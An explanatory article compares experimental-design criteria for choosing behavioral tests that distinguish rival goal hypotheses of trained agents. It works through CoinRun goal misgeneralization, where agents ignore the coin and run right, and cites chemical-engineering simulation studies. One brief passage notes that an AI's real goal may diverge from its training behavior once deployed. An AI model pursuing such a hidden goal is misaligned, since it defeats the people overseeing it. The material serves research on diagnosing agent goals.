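# Choosing the next behavioral test to tell rival goals apart: a comparison of design criteria

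## How a test can tell one goal from another

People often have to infer an agent's goal from its behavior alone, as when a psychologist watches a mouse in a maze or an engineer watches a trained program play a game. But behavior usually fits more than one goal. For example, a neighbor who walks to the station every morning may want the train, or may want a newspaper from the kiosk beside it. Watching for a hundred more mornings won't show which, but watching on a morning when the kiosk is shut might.

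Choosing the most informative test is a problem in experimental design, the part of statistics that deals with deciding in advance which data to collect. Statisticians have argued since the 1950s over how to score a proposed experiment, and their criteria can favor different experiments. The choice of experiment matters when runs are few or expensive, and much less when an investigator can run every experiment a thousand times.

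### The agent that ran past the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Collecting the coin earns the only reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with a numerical reward for success) on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still navigated the levels competently but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the skills carry over to the new situation but the intended goal does not.

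Two descriptions of the agent fit its training equally well: H1, "reach the coin", and H2, "reach the right-hand end". Both lead to the same place in the training levels, so more data of that sort cannot distinguish them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way in *CoinRun*, on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, and H1 and H2 still fit equally well.

Moving the coin to random positions does less than one might expect to distinguish an agent that seeks coins from one that moves right, because the coin is in the path of a right-moving agent more often than not. Armstrong and colleagues ran their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random positions, and it collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A policy of blindly moving right, with some jumping, collected it in 55.50%. The agent's behavior in particular levels convinced Armstrong and colleagues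 that it was not seeking coins. In one level, it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in plain view behind it.

H2, "reach the right-hand end", could itself mean "go to the wall" or "keep moving right", and ordinary levels do not separate those two either. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right, which is strong evidence against "go to the wall". This example also shows that a test can only decide among goals that somebody has thought to list.

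Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring an agent's reward function (a number for each situation, whose total over time the agent tries to maximize) from its behavior. The same behavior can fit more than one reward function. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding ten to each leaves the agent's behavior unchanged in every environment. The ambiguity worth resolving arises when the observed behavior is optimal under two reward functions that would lead to different behavior in another environment. Amin and Singh (2016) call this experimental unidentifiability in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

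Amin and Singh illustrate this with a grid in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value a square y, which it passes through whenever a shortest path allows. If the walls are moved so that x is 11 steps away and y only 4, an agent that values y enough goes there instead. In simulations on 10-by-10 grids, the best single-maze method that Amin and Singh tried still got some square's reward wrong by more than 5 on average, where the top reward was 10. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that observing the agent in two suitably different environments is typically enough to identify the reward. The investigator must still find a suitable environment, often with only a few noisy runs available.

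The same problem arises with language models. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which a computer evaluates an expression such as j + o − 6 after asking the user for the two unknown values. "Ask for whatever is missing" and "ask at least one question before answering" both fit all ten examples. An expression with no unknowns separates the two goals because only the second requires a question. When the user asked for 6 + 2, Gopher replied "What's 6?"

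Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, describes rival accounts of what might drive a powerful AI, including a patchwork of context-dependent habits and an almost arbitrary long-term goal, and points out that each would produce behavior that does well in training. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that near-identical behavior in training can be followed by radically different outcomes in deployment.

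### From a goal to a prediction

A goal predicts behavior only when combined with a rule that connects it to action. A goal hypothesis therefore consists of a candidate goal and the probability of each action the agent could take in a given situation if it had that goal. A test is a situation that the investigator puts the agent in, and the outcome is what the agent then does. These definitions make no claim about the agent's inner life. Shah and colleagues count behavior as consistent with a goal if one can view it as pursuing that goal well, whether or not the agent represents the goal internally or desires it.

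Agents rarely repeat themselves exactly, so we need probabilities to describe their behavior. A rule that assigns probabilities to actions is called a stochastic policy. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find objects of a given color and shape in small mazes. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

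The usual way to get from a goal to a stochastic policy is the softmax rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(a) = exp(β·Q(a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(a′))

Here Q(a) is the value of action a under the goal, meaning the reward the agent can expect after taking it, and the sum runs over all available actions. The inverse temperature β measures how reliably the agent takes the action with the highest Q(a). In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), the agent chooses at random when β = 0 and becomes perfectly rational as β grows without limit.

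At a fork with the coin on the left and the end of the level on the right, left is worth 1 and right is worth 0 under H1. With β = 2.2, the agent goes left with probability e^2.2 / (e^2.2 + 1) = 9.03 / 10.03 = 0.90. H2 swaps the two values, so the probability of going left drops to 0.10. If β were 0, both hypotheses would give 0.5 and the fork could not distinguish them, which is why an unknown β causes so much trouble.

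Brown and Young tested how well the rule describes real agents. They gave each object a single score and let the probability of choosing one object over another depend only on the difference between their scores, which is the softmax rule with two options. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs. On the remaining quarter, the object with the higher score was the one chosen more often 89.73% of the time, although nothing in the training had pushed the agents toward such orderly preferences. This is good support for the rule, but predicting which object an agent will choose more often is easier than predicting the probability of that choice, and criteria for choosing tests mostly need the probability.

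The softmax rule also obeys independence of irrelevant alternatives, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes, so the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. This can produce odd predictions. If a second, identical path to the coin is added at the fork, the predicted chance that the agent heads for the coin rises from 0.90 to 0.95, though its goal has not changed. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) describes a nested version of the rule for options that fall into groups. An investigator who uses the softmax rule always tests the goal and the rule together, so an outcome that seems to count against H1 may instead count against the rule.

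### From an outcome to a belief

Before a test, the investigator gives each hypothesis a probability, the prior. After the outcome o, Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior:

P(H1 | o) = P(H1)·P(o | H1) / [P(H1)·P(o | H1) + P(H2)·P(o | H2)]

If each hypothesis starts at 0.5 and the agent goes left at the fork, toward the coin, the posterior of H1 is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.90. Going left again on a second run raises it to about 0.99, while going right returns it to 0.5. Runs in different environments also combine by multiplying probabilities, and *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this to pool an expert's demonstrations across several environments.

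Langosco and colleagues write down the same kind of posterior over an agent's possible objectives. They acknowledge that a useful prior over all objectives is hard to define and that the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments. Using a short list of candidate goals removes most of the computation, but choosing the prior still takes judgment.

Amin and Singh assume an agent that always acts optimally, so each observation rules out every reward function under which the behavior would have been a mistake. Under a stochastic policy such as softmax, every action, including a mistake, has a nonzero probability, so a single outcome can shift the posterior over goals but can't rule any of them out.

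Bayes' rule also shows that a test can help distinguish H1 from H2 only if they give different distributions over what the agent will do. If an outcome is equally probable under both, that probability cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction and the posterior equals the prior. If this holds for every possible outcome, repeating the test doesn't help.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a training level non-distinguishing when every policy that is optimal for the unintended goal is also optimal for the intended one. This definition suits their purpose of finding training levels that penalize the wrong goal, but it is too coarse for diagnosis. Suppose two equally short routes lead to the coin, and the rival goal is "reach the coin by the upper route". The level is non-distinguishing by their definition,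 since the upper route is also optimal for a plain coin-seeker. Yet a plain coin-seeker choosing at random would take the upper route only half the time, and the chance of it doing so five times in a row is 1 in 32. A few runs would therefore do much to tell the two agents apart.

Tests differ in how much we learn from them, and measuring this takes two more quantities. The first is entropy, the uncertainty of a probability distribution in bits: H = −Σ p·log₂ p. Beliefs split 0.5 and 0.5 have an entropy of 1 bit. Beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of −0.9·log₂ 0.9 − 0.1·log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits, and certainty has an entropy of 0.

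The KL divergence between two distributions over the same outcomes, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(o)·log₂[P(o) / Q(o)], is the average evidence, in bits per observation, that data from P give against Q. In CoinRun, Armstrong and colleagues also trained an agent that did go for the coin, using a proprietary algorithm that proposed two candidate goals and let a human pick the right one. It collected the coin in 71.70% of the randomized levels. If that agent represents H1 and the blind right-moving policy, which scored 55.50%, represents H2, then D = 0.717·log₂(0.717 / 0.555) + 0.283·log₂(0.283 / 0.445) = 0.080 bits per level. An investigator who looked only at whether the agent got the coin would need about a hundred levels to collect 8 bits, or odds of roughly 250 to 1 in favor of H1.

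Swapping the two distributions changes the result to 0.086 bits, because KL divergence depends on which distribution is the true one. The difference is trivial here, but it becomes very large when one distribution gives a tiny probability to an outcome that is common under the other.

### Four tests for the coin agent

Suppose an investigator gives H1 and H2 a prior of 0.5 each, can run one of four levels, and records only whether the agent takes one particular action. The probabilities below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

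| Test | Situation | Recorded behavior | Probability under H1 (coin) | Probability under H2 (right-hand end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two equivalent routes | Takes the upper route | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | Coin and end on opposite sides | Goes to the coin | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| C | Coin slightly off the path | Collects the coin | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| D | Coin down a long detour | Takes the detour | 0.3 | 0.000001 |

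Test B is clearly the best choice. Test A cannot change the posterior, but a criterion that favors unpredictable outcomes would still rate it highly because its outcome is as unpredictable as a coin flip. Test C, like the randomized CoinRun levels, separates the goals only a little, so an investigator would have to repeat it many times.

Test D is harder to judge. If the agent takes the detour, the posterior of H1 jumps to 0.999997. But even a coin-seeker takes the detour only three times in ten, so with equal priors the investigator sees it on about 15% of runs. On the other 85%, the posterior of H1 falls from 0.5 to 0.41. A criterion may also depend on the exact probability that an end-seeker takes the detour, given here as 0.000001. Checking that figure would take millions of runs with a known end-seeker, so in practice it is a guess.

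There are four competing ways to score such tests. The first is expected information gain, which *Optimal experimental design* (2024) traces to a 1956 paper by Lindley. Investigators using it choose the test with the largest expected reduction in entropy over the hypotheses or, following Box and Hill, the test that maximizes an upper bound on that reduction. The second is T-optimality, where investigators choose tests that keep one model's mean predictions as far as possible from the best fit its rival can achieve. *Optimal discrimination designs* (2009) describes KL-optimality as a generalization of this criterion that replaces squared difference with KL divergence. The third is query by committee, where investigators treat the hypotheses as a committee and run the test on which its members disagree most. In the fourth, investigators choose tests that separate hypotheses calling for different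 final decisions, an approach that *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) extends to tests with noisy outcomes.

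## The case for expected information gain and the Box–Hill criterion

Of the four levels for the coin agent, test B looked like the best choice and test A looked like a wasted run. Expected information gain quantifies those judgments.

*Kullback-Leibler Information Function and the Sequential Selection of Experiments* (Sidik, 1972) lists Lindley's 1956 paper among the first to apply information measures to statistical inference. *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models* (Box and Hill, 1967) considers a researcher who can think of several mechanisms for a phenomenon, each leading to a different mathematical model. After every experiment, the researcher calculates which conditions would best discriminate among the models in the next one. An investigator choosing behavioral tests has the same problem, with possible goals in place of mechanisms.

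### How far a test can lower uncertainty

Before test B, the uncertainty is 1 bit. Either outcome leaves posteriors of 0.9 and 0.1, which have an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the expected information gain is 0.531 bits.

Test D takes a little more work because its two outcomes leave different amounts of uncertainty. The 15% of runs in which the agent takes the detour leave hardly any, but the other 85% leave 0.977 bits. The expected remainder is 0.85 × 0.977 = 0.831 bits, and the gain is 0.169 bits. In general:

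Gain = H(prior) − Σ P(o)·H(posterior after o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o. P(o) is the probability of outcome o averaged over the hypotheses, with each hypothesis weighted by its current probability π.

The same quantity has another form, which is often easier to compute. Bayes' rule implies that P(Hᵢ | o) / P(Hᵢ) = P(o | Hᵢ) / P(o). The gain is the average logarithm of the left-hand ratio, taken over every combination of hypothesis and outcome, so it must also equal the average logarithm of the right-hand ratio. Written as entropies, that gives:

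Gain = H(outcome) − Σ πᵢ·H(outcome | Hᵢ)

Expected information gain is how unpredictable the agent's behavior is to the investigator, minus how unpredictable it would still be, on average, if she knew the goal. The subtraction makes this criterion suit stochastic policies, because the agent's own randomness adds nothing to the gain. In test A the outcome has one bit of entropy, but it would also have one bit under either H1 or H2, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. In test C the outcome again has one bit of entropy, but 0.971 bits of that are the agent's own randomness, so the gain is only 0.029 bits.

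The criterion also works for any number of goals and any kind of outcome, numerical or not. The expected gain is never negative, although a single outcome can leave the investigator less certain than before. Gains add up over a series of tests, so the investigator can use them to plan. Eight equally probable goals amount to 3 bits of uncertainty. A test with two outcomes yields at most 1 bit, or at most 0.531 bits if the agent strays from the predicted action one time in ten. Fewer than six such tests can't settle which goal the agent has. Choosing each test for its own gain can still produce a poor series, particularly when the tests have to lead to a decision.

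### Why Box and Hill maximized a bound instead

Box and Hill wanted to maximize this gain, but according to Sidik they found the entropy expression analytically intractable. Their models predicted a measured quantity, such as the yield of a reaction, with Gaussian noise around it. The overall outcome distribution is then a mixture of Gaussians, whose entropy has no closed formula. So they maximized an upper bound on the gain that they could write down.

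To derive it, call the outcome distribution under hypothesis i Pᵢ, and the mixture of all of them M. The gain is the average KL divergence from each hypothesis to the mixture:

Gain = Σ πᵢ·D(Pᵢ‖M)

KL divergence is convex in its second argument, which means that the divergence from Pᵢ to a mixture is at most the average of the divergences from Pᵢ to the mixture's components. Replace D(Pᵢ‖M) by that average, and the result is the Box–Hill bound:

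Gain ≤ Σ πᵢπⱼ·[D(Pᵢ‖Pⱼ) + D(Pⱼ‖Pᵢ)], summed over all pairs of hypotheses

With Gaussian outcomes, each divergence depends only on means and variances. In the version that Schwaab, Silva and colleagues (2006), in *A new approach for sequential experimental design for model discrimination*, give, the bracket for models m and n becomes, up to a constant factor:

(vₘ − vₙ)² / (vₘvₙ) + (ŷₘ − ŷₙ)²·(1/vₘ + 1/vₙ)

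ŷ is a model's predicted mean and v its variance, counting both measurement noise and uncertainty about the model's parameters. Hunter and Reiner had proposed the squared difference (ŷₘ − ŷₙ)² alone two years earlier. Box and Hill objected that a large difference is no use where the noise is also large, and the weights 1/v take care of that.

Meeter, Pirie and Blot remarked in 1970 that it seems strange to maximize an upper bound on the gain, when one would expect to maximize a lower bound (cited in Olofsson, Hebing and colleagues, 2018, *GPdoemd*). A high upper bound doesn't guarantee a high gain. But Meeter, Pirie and Blot also offered a defense, which Sidik repeats. If the investigator knew that Hᵢ was true, she would want as much evidence as possible against each rival, weighted by how seriously she takes it. Since she believes Hᵢ only with probability πᵢ, she multiplies by πᵢ and sums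 over i, which gives the Box–Hill bound.

So the bound does measure the average evidence, in bits, for the true hypothesis against a rival. Yousefi, Pronzato and colleagues (2022) reason similarly in *Active Discrimination Learning for Gaussian Process Models* that an experimenter who doesn't know which model is true can average the KL divergences in the two directions. But evidence and uncertainty are different quantities, and the coin tests show how much they can differ.

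### What goes wrong on test D

| Test | Entropy of the outcome | Average entropy within each goal | Exact gain | Box–Hill bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: two equivalent routes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| B: coin and end on opposite sides | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 1.27 |
| C: coin slightly off the path | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.029 | 0.06 |
| D: coin down a long detour | 0.610 | 0.441 | 0.169 | 1.40 |

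All figures are in bits and assume equal priors. The investigator starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, so she can't learn more than that from any test, yet the bound exceeds 1 bit for both B and D. The overestimate matters because it changes the ranking. The exact gain is three times as large for B as for D, but the bound is larger for D.

The problem comes from the one-in-a-million probability that an end-seeker takes the detour. When the agent does take it, the likelihood ratio is 300,000 to 1, or about 18 bits of evidence. The bound counts all 18, but an investigator who starts at even odds has only 1 bit of uncertainty to remove, however strong the evidence. The exact gain can't exceed this limit because the mixture M always contains Pᵢ with weight πᵢ. Every outcome is therefore at least πᵢ times as probable under M as under Pᵢ, so D(Pᵢ‖M) is at most log₂(1/πᵢ), which is 1 bit for a prior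 of 0.5. D(Pᵢ‖Pⱼ) has no such limit.

The one-in-a-million figure is also a guess, and the bound is very sensitive to it. Lowering the probability from one in a thousand to one in a billion raises the exact gain of test D only from 0.165 to 0.169 bits, but it raises the bound from 0.65 to 2.15 bits. Test D scores higher than test B on the bound when the guess is below about 3.5 in a million.

With two hypotheses, the factor π₁π₂ is the same for every test, so the bound ranks the tests in the same order whatever the investigator currently believes. If she follows it, she will run test D over and over. After three runs of D she names the right goal about 83% of the time, compared with 97% after three runs of B. If the agent is an end-seeker, she needs nine detour-free runs of D to push the probability of the coin hypothesis below 5%, but only two runs of B that both point to the end.

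An investigator with a short list of goals and a handful of possible actions doesn't need the Box–Hill bound, because she can compute the outcome entropy directly as a sum of a few terms. The difficulty that led Box and Hill to use the bound arises when the outcome is a continuous measurement and each model has many unknown parameters. Olofsson, Deisenroth and Misener (2018), in *Design of Experiments for Model Discrimination Hybridising Analytical and Data-Driven Approaches*, cite a sampling method that needed six days of computing to produce two sets of predictions from four models with ten parameters each. They note that the drug experiments such models describe often take one to four days.

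### Repairs from chemical engineering

Most of the later work on the bound came from people choosing between models of chemical reactions, and some of their fixes address problems that don't arise when telling rival goals apart.

Schwaab and colleagues summarize two objections that Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti made in 1983. One was that Box and Hill's recursive updating gives different model probabilities when the same observations are entered in a different order. This is a serious problem when the experimenter refits a chemical model's parameters as data arrive. A goal hypothesis with fixed action probabilities has nothing to refit, and its posterior is a product that does not depend on the order of the observations.

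Their other objection concerned the first term of the Gaussian formula, (vₘ − vₙ)² / (vₘvₙ). It can be large where two models predict the same mean and differ only in variance, so the bound may send the experimenter to conditions where the models' responses hardly differ. Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti proposed a score with no such term:

(ŷₘ − ŷₙ)² / (2σ² + σₘ² + σₙ²)

σ² is the variance of the measurement noise, and σₘ² and σₙ² are the variances that come from each model's uncertain parameters. For a chemist this makes sense, since a model with a wide prediction may only be a model with poorly measured parameters.

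A score based only on the difference between predicted means can miss good evidence about goals. Suppose the investigator records where in a corridor an agent stops, coding the left end as −1, the middle as 0 and the right end as 1. One goal predicts the middle with probability 0.9 and each end with 0.05. Its rival predicts the middle with 0.1 and each end with 0.45. Both means are 0, so the score is 0, but the exact gain is 0.531 bits, the same as for test B. Expected information gain counts the difference in spread, which is part of what a goal predicts about a stochastic agent.

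A third repair by Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti applies better to goals. Posterior probabilities always add up to 1, so one model has to rank first even when all of them are bad, as Schwaab and colleagues note. The repair is to test each model separately with a χ² test, which checks whether the misfit is larger than noise can explain, and to allow for discarding every model. Investigators of goals need some check of this kind, because when the agent's real goal isn't on the list, the posterior for a listed goal may still approach 1.

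Schwaab and colleagues reintroduced the model probabilities, arguing that experimenters should spend their effort on the models still in contention. They computed each model's probability from its χ² fit to all the data at once, so the order of the data doesn't matter, and multiplied the Buzzi-Ferraris score for each pair by (PₘPₙ)^Z. The experimenter chooses Z and then picks the conditions that give the highest score for any single pair. Values of Z above 1 concentrate the effort on the leading models and usually end the search sooner, but with a greater risk of settling on the wrong one.

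The complaint that matters most for a list of several goals came from Michalik and colleagues in 2010. They argued that the Box–Hill and Buzzi-Ferraris criteria reward "lumping", that is, experiments that drive groups of models far apart while the models inside each group stay together. A small example shows the effect. An investigator has four equally probable goals and two candidate tests:

- In the two-way test, goals 1 and 2 lead the agent left with probability 0.999, and goals 3 and 4 lead it right with the same probability.
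- In the four-door test, each goal leads the agent to its own door with probability 0.85 and to each of the others with probability 0.05.

The Box–Hill bound is 4.97 bits for the two-way test and 2.45 for the four-door test, so it strongly favors the two-way test, which separates the pairs. The exact expected gains are 0.99 and 1.15 bits, which slightly favor the four-door test. The two-way test can never yield more than 1 bit because it can't tell goal 1 from goal 2, and the exact criterion accounts for this limit. Much of the lumping problem therefore comes from the bound.

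Michalik and colleagues replaced the bound with a score built on Akaike weights, which compare how well models fit while penalizing those with more parameters. For each model, the experimenter calculates the weight it would receive if the next observation matched its prediction, then averages these weights using the models' prior probabilities. The score is highest where every model would be clearly distinguished from all the others. Buzzi-Ferraris replied that separating two groups of models completely may be more useful than separating every model a little. Olofsson and colleagues plot this trade-off for four models in *GPdoemd*. With little noise, the Akaike criterion selects conditions that separate all four, but as the noise grows it eventually switches to conditions that separate one pair from the other.

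Olofsson and colleagues added a criterion that starts from the entropy of the mixture minus the average entropy of its components. With Shannon's entropy, this difference is exactly the expected information gain, which this literature calls the Jensen–Shannon divergence. To get a closed formula for Gaussian models, they replaced Shannon's entropy with the quadratic Rényi entropy, which is −log Σp² for discrete outcomes. This is sensible for continuous measurements, but it can change how tests rank. On the coin tests, the new criterion gives 0.714 for B, 0.057 for C and 0.032 for D, so it ranks the barely informative test C above D, although D's exact gain is nearly six times C's.

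Other extensions of the Box–Hill criterion handle unknowns other than the model. Hill and Hunter adapted it in 1969 to noise of unknown variance. Borth's 1975 total-entropy criterion adds the expected information about each model's parameters to the expected information about which model is right. This would favor the wrong tests when the aim is to tell goals apart. A level where both goals call for the same route gives no information about the goal, but it may reveal a lot about how reliably the agent plays, so it would score well on total entropy.

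### What the simulations found

Sidik, at NASA's Lewis Research Center, ran one of the early computer studies of the bound. He extended it to linear models with uncertain parameters and used it to choose observations one at a time. In one set of runs, the candidate models were four polynomials, from a constant to a cubic, and each observation could be taken at any of ten points between −1 and 1. When the true model was a straight line, its posterior probability averaged 0.966 after 100 observations and 0.983 after 500.

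Sidik then compared six polynomial models on data generated from 0.5x + 0.1x⁴. After 500 observations, the true quartic model had a posterior probability of 0.029, and the quadratic had 0.941. A quadratic comes very close to this curve over the range Sidik allowed, and Bayes' rule tends to favor the model with fewer parameters when two models make almost the same predictions. Sidik could not tell whether more observations would have corrected the result.

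The small-sample runs are closer to what an investigator of agents faces. Sidik compared three models, one with an effect of x₁ only, one with x₂ only and one with both. The third was true, with both effects equal to 1. The procedure stopped after eight observations, or earlier if some model's posterior probability reached 0.90. With a noise variance of 1 and a prior for the true model's effects centered on the right values, it chose correctly in 77.7% of 1,500 simulations. With the prior centered on zero, it was correct in 60.5%. With the prior still centered on zero, twice the noise variance and a looser stopping threshold of 0.70, it was correct in 13.3%, much worse than picking a model at random.

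Sidik connects this with what Chernoff and Meeter's group had called "initial bungling", because the early tests are only as good as the predictions used to choose them. Allowing sixteen observations nearly closed the gap in the variance-1 case, with 92.7% correct against 96.4%. He recommends vague priors on the parameters and a minimum number of observations before the stopping rule applies. Both suit goal hypotheses whose action probabilities are partly guesswork. But he didn't compare the method with randomly chosen experiments, so his figures measure the whole procedure, not the benefit of the criterion alone. Meeter's group compared Box and Hill's method with a rival by Chernoff and found that it performed quite well.

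The 2018 papers include random choice as a baseline. Olofsson, Deisenroth and Misener simulated four models of a chemical reaction, each with four parameters. They generated data from one model, started with five random observations, and allowed up to forty more. Across 500 simulations, choosing experiments by the Box–Hill criterion, with a stopping rule based on posterior probabilities, identified the right model 86.4% of the time after an average of 2.60 additional experiments. Choosing experiments at random with the same stopping rule identified it 59.0% of the time after an average of 3.43.

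This study's results don't support a ranking of all the criteria. The Akaike criterion succeeded in 62.4% of runs and the Buzzi-Ferraris criterion in 64.2%, but each used its own rule for declaring a winner. Under the χ² rule, random experiments succeeded in 85.8% of runs, more often than the Buzzi-Ferraris criterion, but took an average of 10.39 experiments against 2.87. *GPdoemd* offers a cleaner comparison because Olofsson and colleagues ran their Jensen–Rényi criterion under all three rules. They used four models of ammonia synthesis and 100 sets of starting data, again with up to forty additional experiments.

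| Rule for declaring a winner | Criterion | Average additional experiments | Right model found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior reaches 0.999 | Box–Hill | 20.85 | 81% |
| Posterior reaches 0.999 | Jensen–Rényi | 22.24 | 87% |
| Posterior reaches 0.999 | Random choice | 34.50 | 2% |
| χ² test discards the rest | Buzzi-Ferraris | 20.56 | 81% |
| χ² test discards the rest | Jensen–Rényi | 21.12 | 84% |
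| χ² test discards the rest | Random choice | 14.50 | 10% |
| Akaike weight reaches 0.999 | Akaike weights | 7.11 | 100% |
| Akaike weight reaches 0.999 | Jensen–Rényi | 6.61 | 100% |
| Akaike weight reaches 0.999 | Random choice | 21.25 | 73% |

Choosing experiments by any of the criteria is far better than choosing at random. Random choice looks quick under the χ² test because the averages count only successful runs, and it succeeded only in the easy cases. The differences among the criteria are small, and those in the number of experiments are within the combined standard errors. The rule for declaring a winner matters much more, since the Jensen–Rényi criterion needed about 22 experiments under one rule and fewer than 7 under another.

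This agrees with older reports, cited by Schwaab and colleagues, that extensive simulations had found no systematic difference between the Box–Hill criterion and Hunter and Reiner's squared difference. But these studies all have Gaussian measurement noise. If the total variance is the same in every experiment and for every model, and the models are equally probable, the bound is proportional to the squared difference, so the two criteria can hardly disagree. The variance of an agent's choices, however, depends on their probabilities. An action with probability 0.5 varies a great deal from run to run, and one with probability 0.000001 hardly varies at all. The ammonia study also has no counterpart to tests like D, where the criteria disagree. The near-ties in chemistry are therefore weak evidence that the choice of criterion won't matter for telling goals apart.

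The amount of uncertainty in each model's predictions also affected the results. Olofsson, Deisenroth and Misener repeated the reaction study with each model approximated by a Gaussian process, which adds its own uncertainty to the predictions. The Box–Hill criterion then found the right model in 95.6% of runs instead of 86.4%, but took 4.31 experiments on average instead of 2.60. In *GPdoemd*, Olofsson and colleagues suggest that the added uncertainty made the method more cautious. When comparing goals, this is a reason to avoid action probabilities close to 0 or 1 without good evidence.

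The hardest case Olofsson and colleagues tested was a biochemical network with four candidate models, two of them nearly identical. The simulations started with twenty observations and allowed up to a hundred more. The Box–Hill criterion identified the right model in 15.9% of runs and was inconclusive in 76.2%, because the two similar models' predictions often differed by less than the experimental noise. When they removed the model nearly identical to the true one, the criterion identified the right model in 89.5% of runs. They write that researchers in this position have to reduce the noise or measure something else.

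## The case for T-optimality and KL-optimality

Expected information gain measures how much an investigator expects to learn from a test. T-optimality and KL-optimality are meant to guard against a later objection that the wrong hypothesis also explains the data. They are meant to select tests whose results the wrong hypothesis can't explain, even when it is adjusted to fit them as well as possible.

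The idea grew out of a simpler criterion from Hunter and Reiner, who proposed fitting two competing models to the existing data and then running the experiment where their predictions differ most. Mogalle, Seufert and colleagues (2022) call this the first recorded criterion for discriminating between models in *Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization*. On this criterion, coin test B scores 0.64, D 0.09, C 0.04 and A 0.

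This ranking matches the one from the exact expected information gain, and it takes only one subtraction per test. The scores also barely depend on the guess that distorted the Box–Hill bound. If an end-seeker takes the detour in test D once in a thousand runs instead of once in a million, the test's score is still 0.09.

### Adjusting the wrong hypothesis

The difficulty comes when a hypothesis has an adjustable part. The blind policy that Armstrong and colleagues compared with their CoinRun agent moved right with some jumping, but a right-moving agent could jump often or rarely. Its jump rate is a nuisance parameter, an unknown that affects behavior but isn't what the investigator wants to learn.

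Suppose she can use three levels and records whether the agent jumps at a marked spot. The probabilities are again invented.

| Level | Coin-seeker jumps | Right-mover jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Coin overhead | 0.8 | q |
| Coin overhead, beside a pit | 0.6 | q |
| Nothing overhead | 0.2 | q |

If she guesses that q is 0.2, the squared differences are 0.36, 0.16 and 0, so she does all her runs on the first level. The agent jumps in 80% of them. But a right-mover with q = 0.8 would do the same, and her runs give no evidence against that value of q.

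Atkinson and Fedorov introduced T-optimality in 1975 to deal with this. They score a whole plan of tests instead of a single test. The plan is a design measure ξ, which lists the tests x₁, x₂ and so on with the share of runs w₁, w₂ and so on that each receives. The shares add up to 1, so with 48 runs a share of one third means 16 runs. The score is:

T(ξ) = min over θ of Σ wᵢ·[f₁(xᵢ) − f₂(xᵢ, θ)]²

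Here f₁(x) is the mean outcome of test x under the hypothesis that the investigator treats as true, and f₂(x, θ) is the mean outcome under the rival hypothesis with parameters θ. The investigator first finds the θ that brings f₂ closest to f₁ over the planned tests. The design's score is the misfit that remains, and a T-optimal design maximizes this score.

Any design that uses only one of the three levels scores 0, because some q matches a single probability exactly. Splitting the runs equally between "coin overhead" and "nothing overhead" raises the score to 0.09, because the best compromise, q = 0.5, is wrong by 0.3 at both levels. Choosing designs by this criterion in effect adds a control condition, which scoring tests individually can't do.

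This is a pessimistic way to judge a test. An investigator who thought every value of q equally likely would gain about 0.07 bits about the goal from one run of "coin overhead" alone, since a right-mover would need a fairly high q to jump as often as a coin-seeker. T-optimality counts that gain as zero, but it doesn't require her to say how likely the different jump rates are.

### What the remaining misfit is worth

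López-Fidalgo and Tommasi's review, *Optimal experimental design for model selection*, describes these designs as a way to increase the power of the test between rival models, meaning the probability that the test rejects the wrong model. The usual test is a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the data are under the best-fitting version of each model. The minimization over θ in T(ξ) accounts for this fitting in advance.

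*Optimal discrimination designs* relates T-optimality to statistical power for nested models, where one model contains the other as a special case. When the models differ only slightly and the noise is Gaussian with constant variance σ², the power of the likelihood-ratio test depends on the design through n·T(ξ)/σ², where n is the number of runs and T(ξ) is the design's score. A T-optimal design therefore maximizes power, and a design with half its score needs twice as many runs to match it. A design's efficiency is its score divided by the best possible score.

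Dette, Melas and Shpilev (2012), in *T-optimal designs for discrimination between two polynomial models*, used simulations to compare the power of a T-optimal design with that of an evenly spaced one. They generated data from a curve with a cubic term and tested whether a straight line could explain them. Both designs had 48 observations between −1 and 1. The evenly spaced design placed 12 at each of four points, and the T-optimal design placed 8 at each end and 16 at each of −0.5 and 0.5. With a cubic coefficient of 1, the test rejected the straight line in 21.8% of simulations with the evenly spaced design and 30.1% with the T-optimal design. With a coefficient of 2, the figures were 63.8% and 89.6%. When the data came from a straight line, the test rejected it about 5% of the time with either design, as it should.

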